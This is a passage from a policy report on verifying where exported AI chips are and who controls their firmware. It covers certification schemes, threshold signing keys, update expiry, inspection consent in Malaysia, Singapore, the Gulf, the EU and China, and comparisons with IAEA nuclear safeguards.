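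Makers can avoid some of the delay by starting certification before the chip goes on sale and reusing the same security block in several generations. Samsung and Kioxia already have security components of larger chips, called "sub-chips", in NIST's queue. If Nvidia kept one block for three generations, a laboratory could reuse much of its earlier work, though it would still have to check how each new chip connected to the block.

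The Chip Security Act might leave 95 days between BIS's proposed and final rules, which is too short for a full certification. BIS could accept a laboratory's preliminary report at first and require the certificate later. NIST tried provisional certificates in 2024, but Lawlor says they did little to shorten the overall wait, so BIS would have to set a firm expiry date for any temporary approval.

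### Certificates that other countries accept

Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, would suit these mechanisms better because it covers more than cryptography. A maker lists the security functions it claims for its product, a laboratory tests them, and a national authority issues the certificate. Makers can also use a protection profile, a shared list of requirements for one type of product.

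Evaluations range in depth from evaluation assurance level 1 (EAL1) to EAL7. About 30 countries, including the United States, Japan, Malaysia and Singapore, have agreed to recognise one another's certificates, but normally only up to EAL2. Recognition can extend to EAL4 if the product follows a collaborative protection profile, which experts from several member countries have written together.

EAL2 is low for a device that its owner might attack. Makers of chips for bank cards and passports commonly seek EAL5 or above. If a German laboratory evaluated Nvidia's location feature at EAL5, the agreement would require Malaysia to recognise the result only up to EAL2, though Malaysia could choose to trust the rest. China is not a member of the agreement.

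The European Union has gone further among its own members. Its cybersecurity certification scheme, EUCC, uses Common Criteria and has applied since February 2025. It issues certificates at two levels, "substantial" and "high", and both are valid throughout the EU. A German cloud company could therefore rely on a French certificate for its H100s without having to trust an American agency. The scheme is voluntary unless another EU law requires it, and it does not oblige BIS or Malaysia to recognize a "high" certificate at that level.

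| Scheme | What a certificate would cover | Where it counts | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPS 140-3 | How the chip stores and uses its keys | US and Canadian governments | Whether the location check, meter or throttle works |
| Common Criteria | Whatever functions the maker or profile lists | About 30 countries, usually only up to EAL2 | Deeper testing, unless each country chooses to accept it |
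| EUCC | The same, at "substantial" or "high" | All EU countries | Guaranteed acceptance outside the EU at the higher levels |

The most useful step would be a collaborative protection profile for location checks on AI chips. It could require that the owner cannot read the private key, that the chip answers within a fixed time and that nobody can reinstall old firmware with known faults. It should also list all the information the feature may send and require the laboratory to check whether it sends anything else. That would address the concerns of the owner and the Malaysian government, which a FIPS certificate mostly does not cover. However, writing the profile could easily take a couple of years, and even then recognition would stop at EAL4.

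### What NIST could contribute

CNAS recommended in 2024 that the White House put NIST in charge of a working group on built-in chip mechanisms, with staff from the Energy, Defense and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. NIST would write technical standards and publish reference designs that any chip maker could copy. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would hire people to look for weaknesses and reward outsiders who found them. CNAS suggested starting with a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of existing AI chips, which would need no new hardware.

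NIST is a good choice for the technical work because it already writes the relevant standards and accredits the laboratories that test products against them. It is also trying to automate parts of its validation programme. In *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, Celi, Calis and colleagues acknowledge that reviews have historically struggled to keep pace with new products, and describe a system for submitting test evidence in a standard form. This should speed up routine reviews, but someone will still have to open an AI chip's package and inspect the contents.

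NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Commerce Department created in 2025 out of the former AI Safety Institute, mainly evaluates AI models. It could contribute little to testing whether a chip can fake the timed reply used to check its location. It would be more useful if a FlexHEG had to enforce rules about AI training, because someone would have to define a dangerous training run and check whether the rule catches it.

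Foreign governments may not trust NIST to judge the result. NIST and BIS both belong to the Commerce Department, so the same Secretary would oversee the export rules and the standards for the hardware that enforces them. NIST also published Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers, as a standard and later withdrew it. Aarne and Petrie mention the suspicion that the National Security Agency had deliberately weakened the method. A Malaysian buyer would probably trust a second evaluation by a laboratory in Singapore or Germany more than another American assurance.

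### What a certificate can promise

People with physical access to current secure hardware have repeatedly defeated its protections. A certificate should therefore state which attackers the chip can resist, and for how long, instead of calling it "tamper-proof". Ansari divides attackers into commercial companies, well-resourced non-state groups, and states. CNAS considers how hostile the chip's owner is and whether the owner has to hide its tampering attempts. A chip in Microsoft's own building in Johor may not need the same protection as one that a reseller might ship to Guangzhou.

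BIS could then decide which certificate each sale requires. CNAS proposed export licences that depend on the destination and the device's security features. A chip that shows visible signs of tampering might qualify for export to places where inspectors can visit, while a country that refuses inspections would get only chips with stronger protection.

The evaluation should also estimate the cost of defeating the mechanism on a large scale, as the Chip Security Act would require for future mechanisms. Breaking one chip need not expose the others if each has its own key, but if they share a secret, one successful attack could defeat the mechanism on all of them. Because researchers keep finding new weaknesses, NIST or another certifier would need a quick way to suspend a certificate and a policy for the chips already in use. BIS might respond to a suspension by ordering more inspections until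 the maker fixed the fault.

### Keys in the hands of one company or government

Certification can show how a chip works on the day of the test. Whoever can sign new firmware can change how it works afterwards.

The chip maker currently holds the signing key. Nvidia, for example, can repair faults quickly, and its engineers understand the code. But it could use the same key to approve either a location check or a kill switch. Nvidia has strong commercial reasons not to impose a kill switch on its customers, but as an American company it would have to obey a valid US order to do so. A thief who stole the key could do similar damage.

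A government could hold the keys instead. CNAS suggested that either the manufacturer or a regulator could issue the renewable licences that keep a chip running. BIS would have clearer public authority than Nvidia to refuse a licence, but it would have to renew licences for chips around the world on time. BIS struggles to complete its post-shipment checks, which makes it an unpromising candidate for that job. Foreign buyers would also dislike giving the US government direct control over their data centres.

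Dividing the keys between two agencies of the same government would not help much. The Clinton administration tried this in the 1990s with the Clipper chip, which few people bought. It split the chip's decryption keys between NIST and the Treasury Department, so officials would have needed both halves to read a message. This made secret misuse by one agency harder, but it gave no protection if the government as a whole decided to misuse the keys.

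For firmware, a better division would require two signatures on every update, one from Nvidia and one from an independent laboratory that had examined the code. Neither could then add a hidden feature without the other's signature. A public log of every signed update would let the owner in Johor check that its chips were getting the same firmware as everyone else's. But urgent repairs would have to wait for the laboratory.

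Someone also has to plan for a lost or stolen key. The unalterable public key used in offline licensing stops a smuggler from substituting his own, but it also stops the licensing body from replacing it if the matching private key is lost or stolen. Unless the maker built in a spare, chips already sold would still accept only licenses signed with the old key.

### Five parties, three signatures

Several governments could share control by requiring a minimum number of signatures. Suppose the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Malaysia and Singapore each hold one key, and the chips accept a rule change once any three have signed it. If *n* is the number of parties and *k* the number of signatures required:

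refusals needed to block a change = *n* − *k* + 1 = 5 − 3 + 1 = 3

The United States could not change the rules alone, or with only Japan's help. But the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, which all supply chips or chipmaking equipment, could together impose a rule that Malaysia and Singapore both opposed. The two host countries would need one more party to block it. Aarne and Petrie give the number of votes needed to block as *n* − *k*, which is one too few, because two refusals would still leave the three signatures that the chips require.

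Raising the requirement protects the minority but makes deadlock more likely:

| Signatures required | Who can impose a change | Who can block one | Lost keys the scheme can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | Any one party | Only all five together | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | Any three | Any three | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | Any four | Any two | 1 |
| 5 of 5 | All five together | Any one | 0 |

In the three-signature version, a thief would also need three keys, and with them could rewrite the rules on every chip.

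The parties could also have different numbers of votes. If the United States had three votes, four other parties had one each, and a change needed five of the seven votes, the United States could block any change by itself and pass one with the support of any two others. Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to insist on something like this, because a group of states could otherwise write a rule that slowed down a particular country's chips or models. They therefore prefer a small group of approvers who must all agree. The drawback is that the member least worried about a risk decides how strict the rules are.

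Licences need a different rule, because refusing to sign one can shut a chip down. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip running, so disabling it would require all of them to agree. This would reassure the owner in Johor but would suit American export controls poorly. If Malaysia kept signing licences for chips that had gone missing, the other four governments could not stop those chips from working. BIS would probably want a unilateral veto, which is the power foreign buyers fear most.

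### When an update expires

FlexHEG updates would expire, because otherwise a chip could keep following old rules by never installing new ones. In Aarne and Petrie's version, a chip whose update had expired would lock or fall back to a basic set of permitted uses. But if the approvers could not agree on the next update, this would happen to every chip. One government could therefore threaten to withhold its signature until the others met its demands. If that government had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips, it could disable everyone else's and keep using its own.

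Their solution is to require fewer signatures to extend the current rules than to change them. For example, all five parties might have to sign a rule change, while any three could extend the existing rules for another three months. Three parties would then have to refuse to sign, instead of one, to stop the chips.

But extensions create an opportunity to cheat. Suppose all five governments approve a stricter rule after a serious incident. If one signature were enough for an extension, Japan could publicly accept the new rule while secretly extending the old one for chips in its own data centres. Those chips could not detect that a newer update existed. If an extension requires three signatures, Japan would need two other governments to collude with it.

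Attestation would help here too, since each chip could prove which version it was running. Chips could also block a return to an older version after an update. A government could still claim that some of its chips were lost and so couldn't provide this proof. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each government's signing key inside a secure device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details to future research, so nobody should rely on this safeguard yet.

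### What would make a FlexHEG trustworthy

Shared keys are useful only if every party believes the keys control the chips. Aarne and Petrie say this requires a design that rival governments can examine, a manufacturing process they can watch, and agreed rules for updates.

Researchers have considered three ways to get a trusted design. Governments could examine an existing one, preferably open-source, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, which are both projects for the security component that checks a chip's firmware. They could design a new one together, with each country justifying its choices. Or two groups of countries could each supply a security processor, and the device would lock itself if the two processors gave different results. In the researchers' illustration, the second processor might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5% of the chip's price to 10%, adding about $2,500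 on a $50,000 chip.

The best approach may differ by component. Outside experts can check software and the logical design of a processor after someone else has written them, and can sometimes prove mathematically that they are correct. Physical enclosures are harder to assess in this way, so Aarne and Petrie think joint design may be most necessary for them.

A factory could still build something different from the approved design. Aarne and Petrie propose that one organisation make the security processors and another test them, with representatives of each major group of countries present at the factory. Customers would receive randomly chosen devices, so a buyer could not arrange to get a batch that an accomplice had altered. Security researchers would also get random samples to attack.

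About one finished device in every 1,000 would go through much more thorough testing, and some of those would undergo detailed imaging to compare them with the design. If these tests always recognise an altered device, the chance of catching at least one is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − 1/1,000)<sup>number of altered devices</sup>

The chance that this sampling catches at least one altered device is about 63% if there are 1,000 of them, about 86% if there are 2,000 (enough to fill the Johor data centre), and 1% if there are only ten. Sampling is therefore a reasonable defence against someone who wants a large secret cluster, but a poor one against someone who needs only a few chips. Aarne and Petrie point out that stealing a powerful model might require just one compromised device.

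This much supervision would be excessive for a location check on ordinary exports to Malaysia, because a mistake usually leads to a visit from an inspector. Open firmware, a second laboratory's evaluation and a public record of updates would be much cheaper. But once a signature can shut down another country's data centres, that country has good reason to ask for nearly everything on Aarne and Petrie's list.

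## How would the mechanisms fit the laws of other countries?

American export rules can apply to a chip in a Johor data centre for the rest of the chip's life, but the data centre is on Malaysian territory. International law distinguishes the power to make rules from the power to enforce them. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission, though it has much more freedom to pass laws about what people do there. BIS can therefore forbid the Johor operator to sell its chips to a buyer in Guangzhou, and can cut off the operator's supply if it does, but it can't send an officer into the data centre unless Malaysia agrees.

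Court orders run into the same problem. An American judge can order Nvidia to hand over records it keeps anywhere in the world, because Nvidia is an American company, but an order against the Johor operator has little effect unless a Malaysian court or ministry backs it. The two countries have had a treaty on mutual legal assistance since 2009, but it covers criminal cases and would not help with a routine check on 2,000 chips.

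Remote checks are the easiest to reconcile with Malaysian sovereignty. If the operator agrees in its purchase contract to respond to a landmark server in Singapore, no American official exercises power in Malaysia. A host country could still forbid the reply. China's Data Security Law, for example, bars organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement agencies without official approval, and sending a signed reply to BIS would probably count as doing so.

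### The 2004 understanding with China

The United States has negotiated this kind of consent before, even with China. Until 2004, China limited the number and scope of visits by American officials to check on exported goods. That April, the two countries' commerce ministries agreed on procedures for the visits and a way to discuss problems. The Commerce Department's *U.S., China Reach Agreement on Export Controls, Trade Promotion* (2004) called this agreement an "end-use visit understanding".

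The text is classified, but the Government Accountability Office's review *Export Controls* (2008) describes some of its workings. China allowed more visits than before, but the procedure required an End-User Statement, which China's Ministry of Commerce issues for a particular purchase. The ministry therefore had a say before the goods left the United States.

BIS was meanwhile setting licence conditions that it could not carry out by itself. GAO found that the Commerce Department approved 1,466 licences between 2002 and 2007 to send chipmaking equipment and materials to China, and that 903 of them required a visit after delivery. Visits for these goods remained limited, but the Commerce Department would not let GAO publish the number.

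The understanding was also narrow. In 2007 BIS began letting a few trusted Chinese companies receive goods without individual licences if they accepted on-site reviews. China objected that no one had agreed to such reviews, and in October its commerce ministry prohibited Chinese companies from hosting foreign officials for export control investigations without the ministry's permission. The dispute lasted until January 2009, when the two governments reached a second classified agreement. A new agreement on AI chips would therefore have to explicitly include timed location checks and random return requests, because consent to a visit does not obviously cover either.

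Even an agreed visit could be too short to help much. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former senior Commerce official, recalled that China sometimes gave BIS only half a day for a check, according to Export Compliance Daily (2022). Half a day is enough time to count 250 servers but not to open many of them.

In October 2022 BIS tried pressure instead. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* describes the policy. If a company has not completed a check within 60 days of the request, BIS puts it on the Unverified List, which makes American goods harder for it to buy. If its government's lack of cooperation is still preventing the check 60 days later, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Entity List. Penalizing a company for its government's refusal seems unfair, but it gives the company a strong reason to lobby its own ministry.

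The policy seems to have had some effect. BIS recorded 62 post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2022 and 238 in fiscal year 2023, which began six days before the new policy, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). China also lifted its Covid restrictions that winter, so the threat of blacklisting can't explain the whole increase. The 238 verifications amount to about one for every 8,000 exports. Over five years, BIS never carried out 23 of the 642 verifications it had approved, which the auditors blamed on BIS's own supervision.

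### Malaysia

Malaysia can act against chip smugglers under its own law. Its Strategic Trade Act of 2010 controls exports of sensitive goods. In July 2025 the trade ministry added requirements for exporting American AI chips or moving them through the country, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). If the Johor operator secretly sent 200 H100s to Guangzhou, it would now be breaking Malaysian law as well as American law. Malaysian officers could investigate on their own authority, so nobody would have to negotiate access for BIS.

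These rules apply to chips leaving Malaysia or passing through it. Malaysia has kept no equivalent record of chips imported to stay in the country. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament on 1 December 2026, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He has asked the United States for a list of the importers.

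Johari had announced a remedy on 12 November, under which data centres will have to disclose their operators, locations, electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. The duty will cover only chips subject to American export controls. Malaysia has approved 117 data centre projects, 55 of which have started operating, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). The Digital Ministry is drafting a wider data centre bill and expects to bring it to Parliament in 2027.

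The plan would give Malaysia the beginnings of a chip registry, but the minister has not said whether it will include serial numbers or inspections. If the registry held only a count, an official who found servers for 2,000 chips in Johor could not tell whether 200 of the chips were dummies. Electricity records would not help much, because an H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 200 missing chips would reduce demand by about 140 kilowatts, or 0.14% of the load at a 100-megawatt site.

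Information about customers will be harder to get. Royce Tan, a bank analyst, said in comments published by The Jakarta Post that most operators have signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. Colocation companies, which rent space and power to people who bring their own servers, may not know who ultimately uses the chips. Tan wants a confidential channel for reporting to the authorities. This seems a sensible first step, since few operators will volunteer a client list that might leak to competitors.

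Malaysia also has to decide what evidence is enough to act on. In November, Johari said the government would need to know who had re-exported chips and see the shipping manifests before it could proceed, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. Smugglers' manifests are usually inaccurate. A signed reply showing that a chip was nowhere near Malaysia would be a good substitute if Malaysian officials and courts accepted it, and someone should settle that before the first case.

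The November 2026 rule restricts what the Johor operator may rent to a Beijing company, but Malaysia has no matching offence. When reporters asked on 12 November about Speedmatrix, the Malaysian unit of Megaspeed, Johari replied that if a company bought chips for its own data centres, he could not see which law to use, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Within a week, Malaysia was investigating the unit anyway. The second finance minister has since promised that Malaysia "will comply" with American rules, and the government has pledged to tell data centres not to serve blacklisted firms. A future government could drop these political commitments without repealing a law.

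For now, the United States and Malaysia each have only part of what a registry needs. BIS will learn buyers' names from the licence applications that ordinary sales to Malaysia now require, while Malaysia can send officials to the buildings that house the chips. American law keeps licence information confidential unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. Giving Malaysia's trade ministry a list of importers would probably meet that test easily.

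### Singapore

Singapore Customs enforces the country's Strategic Goods (Control) Act, which covers exports, transit, transhipment and brokering. The government said in early 2025 that it has no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it expects companies to take account of them. An American rule on AI chips would therefore have no direct legal force in Singapore unless the country adopted something similar.

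In February 2025 Singapore's prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to server suppliers about who would end up with the equipment. The servers, which may have contained Nvidia chips, had gone on to Malaysia. Singapore can bring such a charge without taking any view of American policy towards China, because the alleged offence is lying to a seller.

Purchase contracts can help because countries that do not want to police American export controls might still be willing to prosecute dishonest buyers. Suppose a buyer in Singapore signs a declaration that 300 servers will stay at a named address and answer location checks there. If the chips later reply from somewhere else, or someone finds them in Shanghai, the declaration is evidence in an ordinary fraud case.

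### The Gulf states

The governments of the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have negotiated with the United States for chips. In May 2025, as part of a deal for a huge data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, the UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to protect American technology from diversion. That November the US Commerce Department approved sales of the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain, subject to security and reporting requirements.

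The Emirates has since received even better terms. BIS gave it special treatment in a July 2026 rule and presumes that it will approve any exports there that still need a licence, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The November rule that confirmed this presumption also introduced a new licence requirement for Malaysian buyers.

Deals like these suit hardware mechanisms well because the few buyers each want tens of thousands of chips, and the US government can ask for a working location check and access for inspectors before it approves the next batch. An American negotiator has much less to offer a reseller in Kuala Lumpur who wants a single order of 300 servers.

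The weakness is that the host state is also close to the buyer. G42's chairman is the Emirates' national security adviser, so if BIS asked the Emirati government to confirm where G42's chips were, it would more or less be asking the owner. The checks therefore need someone independent of both. American companies are due to operate data centres on the Abu Dhabi campus, and they could provide the signed statements that the Chip Security Act's June text would accept, though BIS would still want to visit occasionally.

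### The European Union

European law contains most of the parts of a chip control system, but they are spread across laws with different purposes, and none of those laws was written for an American exporter that distrusts its customers.

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation governs exports of civilian goods with military uses. National authorities issue licences and can demand information from exporters and enter the premises of companies involved in an export. These powers could help BIS if a German company were reselling H100s to a suspicious buyer in Central Asia. But the regulation mainly concerns goods leaving the EU. Moving most listed goods from Germany to Poland needs no licence, and the regulation does not require a data centre that merely keeps its chips to report where they are.

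The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for digital products sold in the EU, and most of these requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Some would help the mechanisms, because manufacturers will have to protect firmware against tampering and fix security faults, and attestation needs both. The Act also puts certain tamper-resistant products in categories that face stricter assessment. If a FlexHEG's sealed enclosure counted as a "hardware device with a security box", the Commission could eventually require it to have a certificate under a European scheme such as EUCC.

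Other parts of the Act work against the mechanisms, because the Act aims to protect a product's owner. Products must process only the data they need for their intended purpose, and if they monitor their own activity for security, users must be able to opt out. Nvidia could argue that a location check is a different kind of monitoring, and might win. A chip that shut down when its licence lapsed would be harder to defend, because products must also protect the availability of their basic functions.

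The mismatch is clearest in the reporting rules. Since September 2026 manufacturers have had to report "actively exploited" vulnerabilities within 24 hours. The Act defines these as faults that a malicious actor has exploited without the permission of the system's owner. A smuggler who extracts the private key from a chip he has bought is the owner, so he is not acting without the owner's permission. Nvidia might therefore have no duty to tell European authorities about the attack that would matter most to BIS.

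The AI Act comes closest to giving Europe its own use for a mechanism. A developer whose general-purpose model passes 10<sup>25</sup> training operations must notify the Commission within two weeks, wherever the training took place, if it wants to sell the model in the EU. The Commission can change the threshold without passing a new law, as Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, point out. Suppose a developer rents all 2,000 H100s in Johor, each capable of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and keeps them 40% busy:

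2,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 7.9 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second

10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (7.9 × 10<sup>17</sup>) ≈ 12.6 million seconds, or 146 days

A signed meter reading would help the Commission check a developer's claim that it had stopped after 140 days. But the AI Act does not let the Commission order Nvidia to build the meter, because the Act's duties fall on the companies that develop and supply AI. The Commission could offer to accept signed readings as evidence, which might create some demand for them.

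BIS would also meet resistance if it asked European cloud companies for records about their customers. The EU's Data Act requires these companies to guard against foreign government access to non-personal data where that access would break EU or national law, and privacy law protects information about individuals. Asking for a chip's serial number and reply time should cause much less trouble than asking for a list of customers.

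The EU's Blocking Statute forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign laws, currently American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. Adding American chip controls to the list would be a serious escalation, and probably an unlikely one while the required feature only reports a chip's location. It might become more likely if the feature could also disable chips remotely.

### Why the Wassenaar Arrangement could not run the checks

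One way to avoid all these separate negotiations would be to use the Wassenaar Arrangement, which already coordinates export controls. Founded in 1996, it has 42 member states, which agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use goods. Al Ramiah and colleagues include it among their models for governing AI computing, alongside the nuclear and chemical weapons regimes.

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a poor model for verification. Its members exchange information about some of their exports, but each writes its own laws and decides on its own licences. The small secretariat in Vienna has no inspectors, no laboratory and no power to punish anyone. If the members listed the H100, each government would be expected to control its export, but nobody would check whether a particular H100 was still in Johor, Malaysia. Malaysia, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and China are not members, although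 Singapore bases much of its control list on Wassenaar's.

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement could still use its control lists to agree on a technical definition of a controlled AI chip, and even on a lighter rule for chips with a certified location feature. Wassenaar already exempts some mass-market encryption products in a similar way. But every change requires consensus, and Russia, which is a member, has blocked many proposed additions since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It also has little reason to support controls that the United States would use against it.

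The allies have mostly worked around this. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls on chipmaking machines in 2023 after talks with Washington. In September 2024 BIS created a licence exception for trade in certain quantum and semiconductor items with countries that have adopted equivalent controls. The EU updated its common list in 2025 with items that Wassenaar had failed to adopt, including some advanced computing chips.

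BIS's 2024 exception is the most interesting of these for hardware mechanisms because it rewards a country for having a good system of its own. BIS could offer similar treatment to countries that keep a chip registry and carry out inspections. Small groups of countries can also act quickly. But the countries most willing to join tend to be those that make chips or chipmaking machines, and smugglers need only one reasonably well-connected country outside the group.

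### China's objection

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator gave two reasons, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025): American lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry tracking features, and American AI experts had said that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

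The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor in the H20. Its claim about remote shutdown also went too far, since in 2026 Ansari still rated that technology as needing research. But its claim about location was reasonable. Nvidia was privately demonstrating location software within months, and Representative Foster had openly proposed stopping unlicensed chips from starting.

American officials reason similarly about Chinese products. BIS itself did not need to find a backdoor before it barred certain Chinese software and hardware from connected cars in January 2025. It acted partly because someone in China might use the technology to collect data or control the vehicles remotely.

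Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denied that its chips contain any of these, and compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It distinguished this from optional software that customers install knowingly and control themselves. The distinction was fair at the time, but it weakened in November 2026, when Nvidia decided to make its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for foreign neoclouds.

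China also has a commercial reason to distrust American chips, because it wants its companies to buy Chinese ones. In January 2026 officials told some technology companies that they could buy Nvidia's H200 only in special circumstances, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026). In May China banned imports of some Nvidia chips. It's hard to say how much these restrictions were about security, and China can act on both motives at once.

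Nvidia may therefore lose fewer Chinese sales to tracking features than the industry fears, because it is already losing so many to other policies. Tencent is considering moving up to half of its 2027 Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers, according to Business Standard's *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to Chinese chipmakers* (2026). The article's sources blame new American limits on renting chips abroad, and also say that Chinese factories can't keep up with demand.

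The greater commercial risk is in countries that can still choose their chip suppliers. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that buyers in Asia, the Middle East and Europe may turn to suppliers they consider more neutral. It points to allies that reconsidered the American F-35 fighter, partly over control of its software. The comparison is suggestive, but those allies had other fighters to choose from, whereas a Malaysian company that wants thousands of top-end AI chips has few good alternatives today. It will have more if Huawei can expand production.

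### Keeping the data in the host country

The Chip Security Act's June text addresses some of these conflicts. It would require the Commerce Secretary to explain how the rules could apply in countries with data localisation or privacy laws, and to allow flexibility where those laws call for a new approach. Localisation laws require organisations to store certain data inside the country, as Indonesia's rules do for many public bodies.

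One option is to put a landmark server in the host country and keep the detailed records there. A landmark in Kuala Lumpur could challenge the chips in Johor, check their signatures and send BIS only each chip's serial number and a pass or fail result, so BIS would learn nothing about the data centre's network or customers.

BIS would then have to trust whoever timed the replies. A second landmark in Singapore could repeat the test on a random sample of chips. If a chip passed the test from Malaysia but consistently failed it from Singapore, the two governments would have a specific discrepancy to investigate.

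### Three ways to get consent

| Approach | What would happen in Johor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral agreement | BIS officers visit under agreed procedures, probably with Malaysian officials | Delay, and limits on what the visit covers |
| Mutual recognition of audits | An auditor approved in one country inspects, and both governments accept the report | Both countries need comparable standards |
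| Checks run by the host state | Malaysian officers inspect and report the result to BIS | Malaysia may not want to find a problem |

A bilateral agreement gives BIS the most direct evidence, and suits the Gulf, where a few large deals give Washington strong bargaining power. Its weakness is that an owner could install dummy servers between the request and the visit. BIS could reduce this problem by challenging every chip remotely on the day it asked for access. The owner could still bring missing chips back before the inspectors arrived, but BIS would already have a record of the chips that failed to reply.

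Mutual recognition would suit Europe better. A German auditor could visit a German data centre under an ordinary contract, with no foreign officials involved, and BIS could accept the report if it trusted Germany's supervision of auditors. But BIS does not yet have accredited auditors of its own for Europe to recognise, so mutual recognition will take longer.

For Malaysia, checks by the host state look like the best start. Johari has said that American authorities can ask his government to confirm information about re-exported chips. Malaysian officers have the legal powers that BIS lacks, and they can reach Johor the same day. But data centre and cloud projects accounted for more than a third of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. An official who exposes a large diversion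 may therefore be unpopular.

To change that calculation, the Commerce Department has said that it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or blacklisting, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). These threats might make Malaysia search harder for evasion, but they might also make it reluctant to report what it finds. It would be better to give faster licences to buyers in countries that share their inspection results, including unfavourable ones, and let BIS join a random sample of inspections.

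None of these approaches would get inspectors into a Chinese data centre without Beijing's agreement. That matters a great deal for chips sold legally to China, and for any treaty under which the United States and China would check each other's AI training. It matters less for export controls, because BIS mostly needs to know that a chip exported to Malaysia, for example, is still there, and Malaysia can help it check.

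## What do older systems of cross-border monitoring show?

Governments have let outsiders place monitoring devices on their territory before. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear material with sealed cameras. The European Union requires lorries to carry a digital tachograph, a sealed recorder that logs driving time. In both systems the device stays with the people it monitors for months or years, as an AI chip in a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, would.

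### How nuclear safeguards work

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The model agreement, IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), commits a state to accept checks on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, so that the agency can verify that none has gone into weapons. By June 2025, 191 states had agreements in force, according to IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). These states consented once, by treaty, whereas BIS mostly has to ask for consent to each visit.

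Fournier (2016), in *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7*, describes the equipment. When a reactor operator moves used fuel from a cooling pond to long-term storage, the checks go roughly like this:

1. The state declares how much fuel there is and where it is going.
2. Cameras around the pond take a picture at set intervals, anywhere from every second to every ten minutes or more.
3. During the journey, a battery-powered detector on the cask measures radiation, which would change if someone altered the contents.
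4. At the storage site, more detectors and cameras record the loading.
5. Inspectors compare the pictures and readings with the declaration, and visit to check the seals and the fuel itself.

The interval between pictures depends on how long cheating would take. Moving heavy casks is slow because it requires a crane, so a camera in a storage hall can take pictures less often than one in an enrichment plant. By the same logic, location checks on chips do not need to be very frequent. A chip that has gone from Johor to Guangzhou will probably stay there, so a weekly check would detect the move about as reliably as an hourly one.

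Seals show whether anyone has opened a container. The traditional metal seal has unique markings inside, which the agency records before use and checks in Vienna afterwards. Electronic seals send pulses of light around a loop of optical fibre and log every opening. Plant operators may open some of these themselves, and inspectors later compare the log with the work the operator declared. A similar seal on a server rack would let the Johor operator replace a broken chip without waiting for an inspector.

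In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

### Who owns the cameras and reads the data

The agency owns most of the equipment. In June 2025 its safeguards department had about 55,600 items in its asset registry, including laboratory and computer equipment. Together they had cost more than €259 million. Some devices are for "joint use" with national or regional authorities, which may supply the cameras or help maintain them.

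The equipment either sends its pictures and readings to the agency's offices over a secure link or stores them on site until an inspector collects them. Software picks out the images that show movement, and a person then decides whether the movement fits what the operator declared. According to *Containment and Surveillance* (2008), a chapter on this equipment, the two basic requirements are that the device works throughout an inspector's absence, which might be three months, and that anyone reading the data can recognise a forgery.

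Host states also want to know what is inside the monitoring equipment they receive. When the IAEA supplied new cameras for an Iranian centrifuge workshop in December 2021, Iran carried out its own technical inspection first, as Israel Hayom's *Iran says inspecting new IAEA surveillance cameras for nuclear site* (2021) reported. Malaysia could reasonably ask to inspect a landmark server in the same way.

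The comparison with chips is weakest on ownership. The IAEA's inspectors own the cameras they use to monitor uranium, and the cameras are separate from the uranium. A chip that attests to its own identity is both the monitoring device and the thing being monitored, and the party under suspicion, not BIS, would own all of it.

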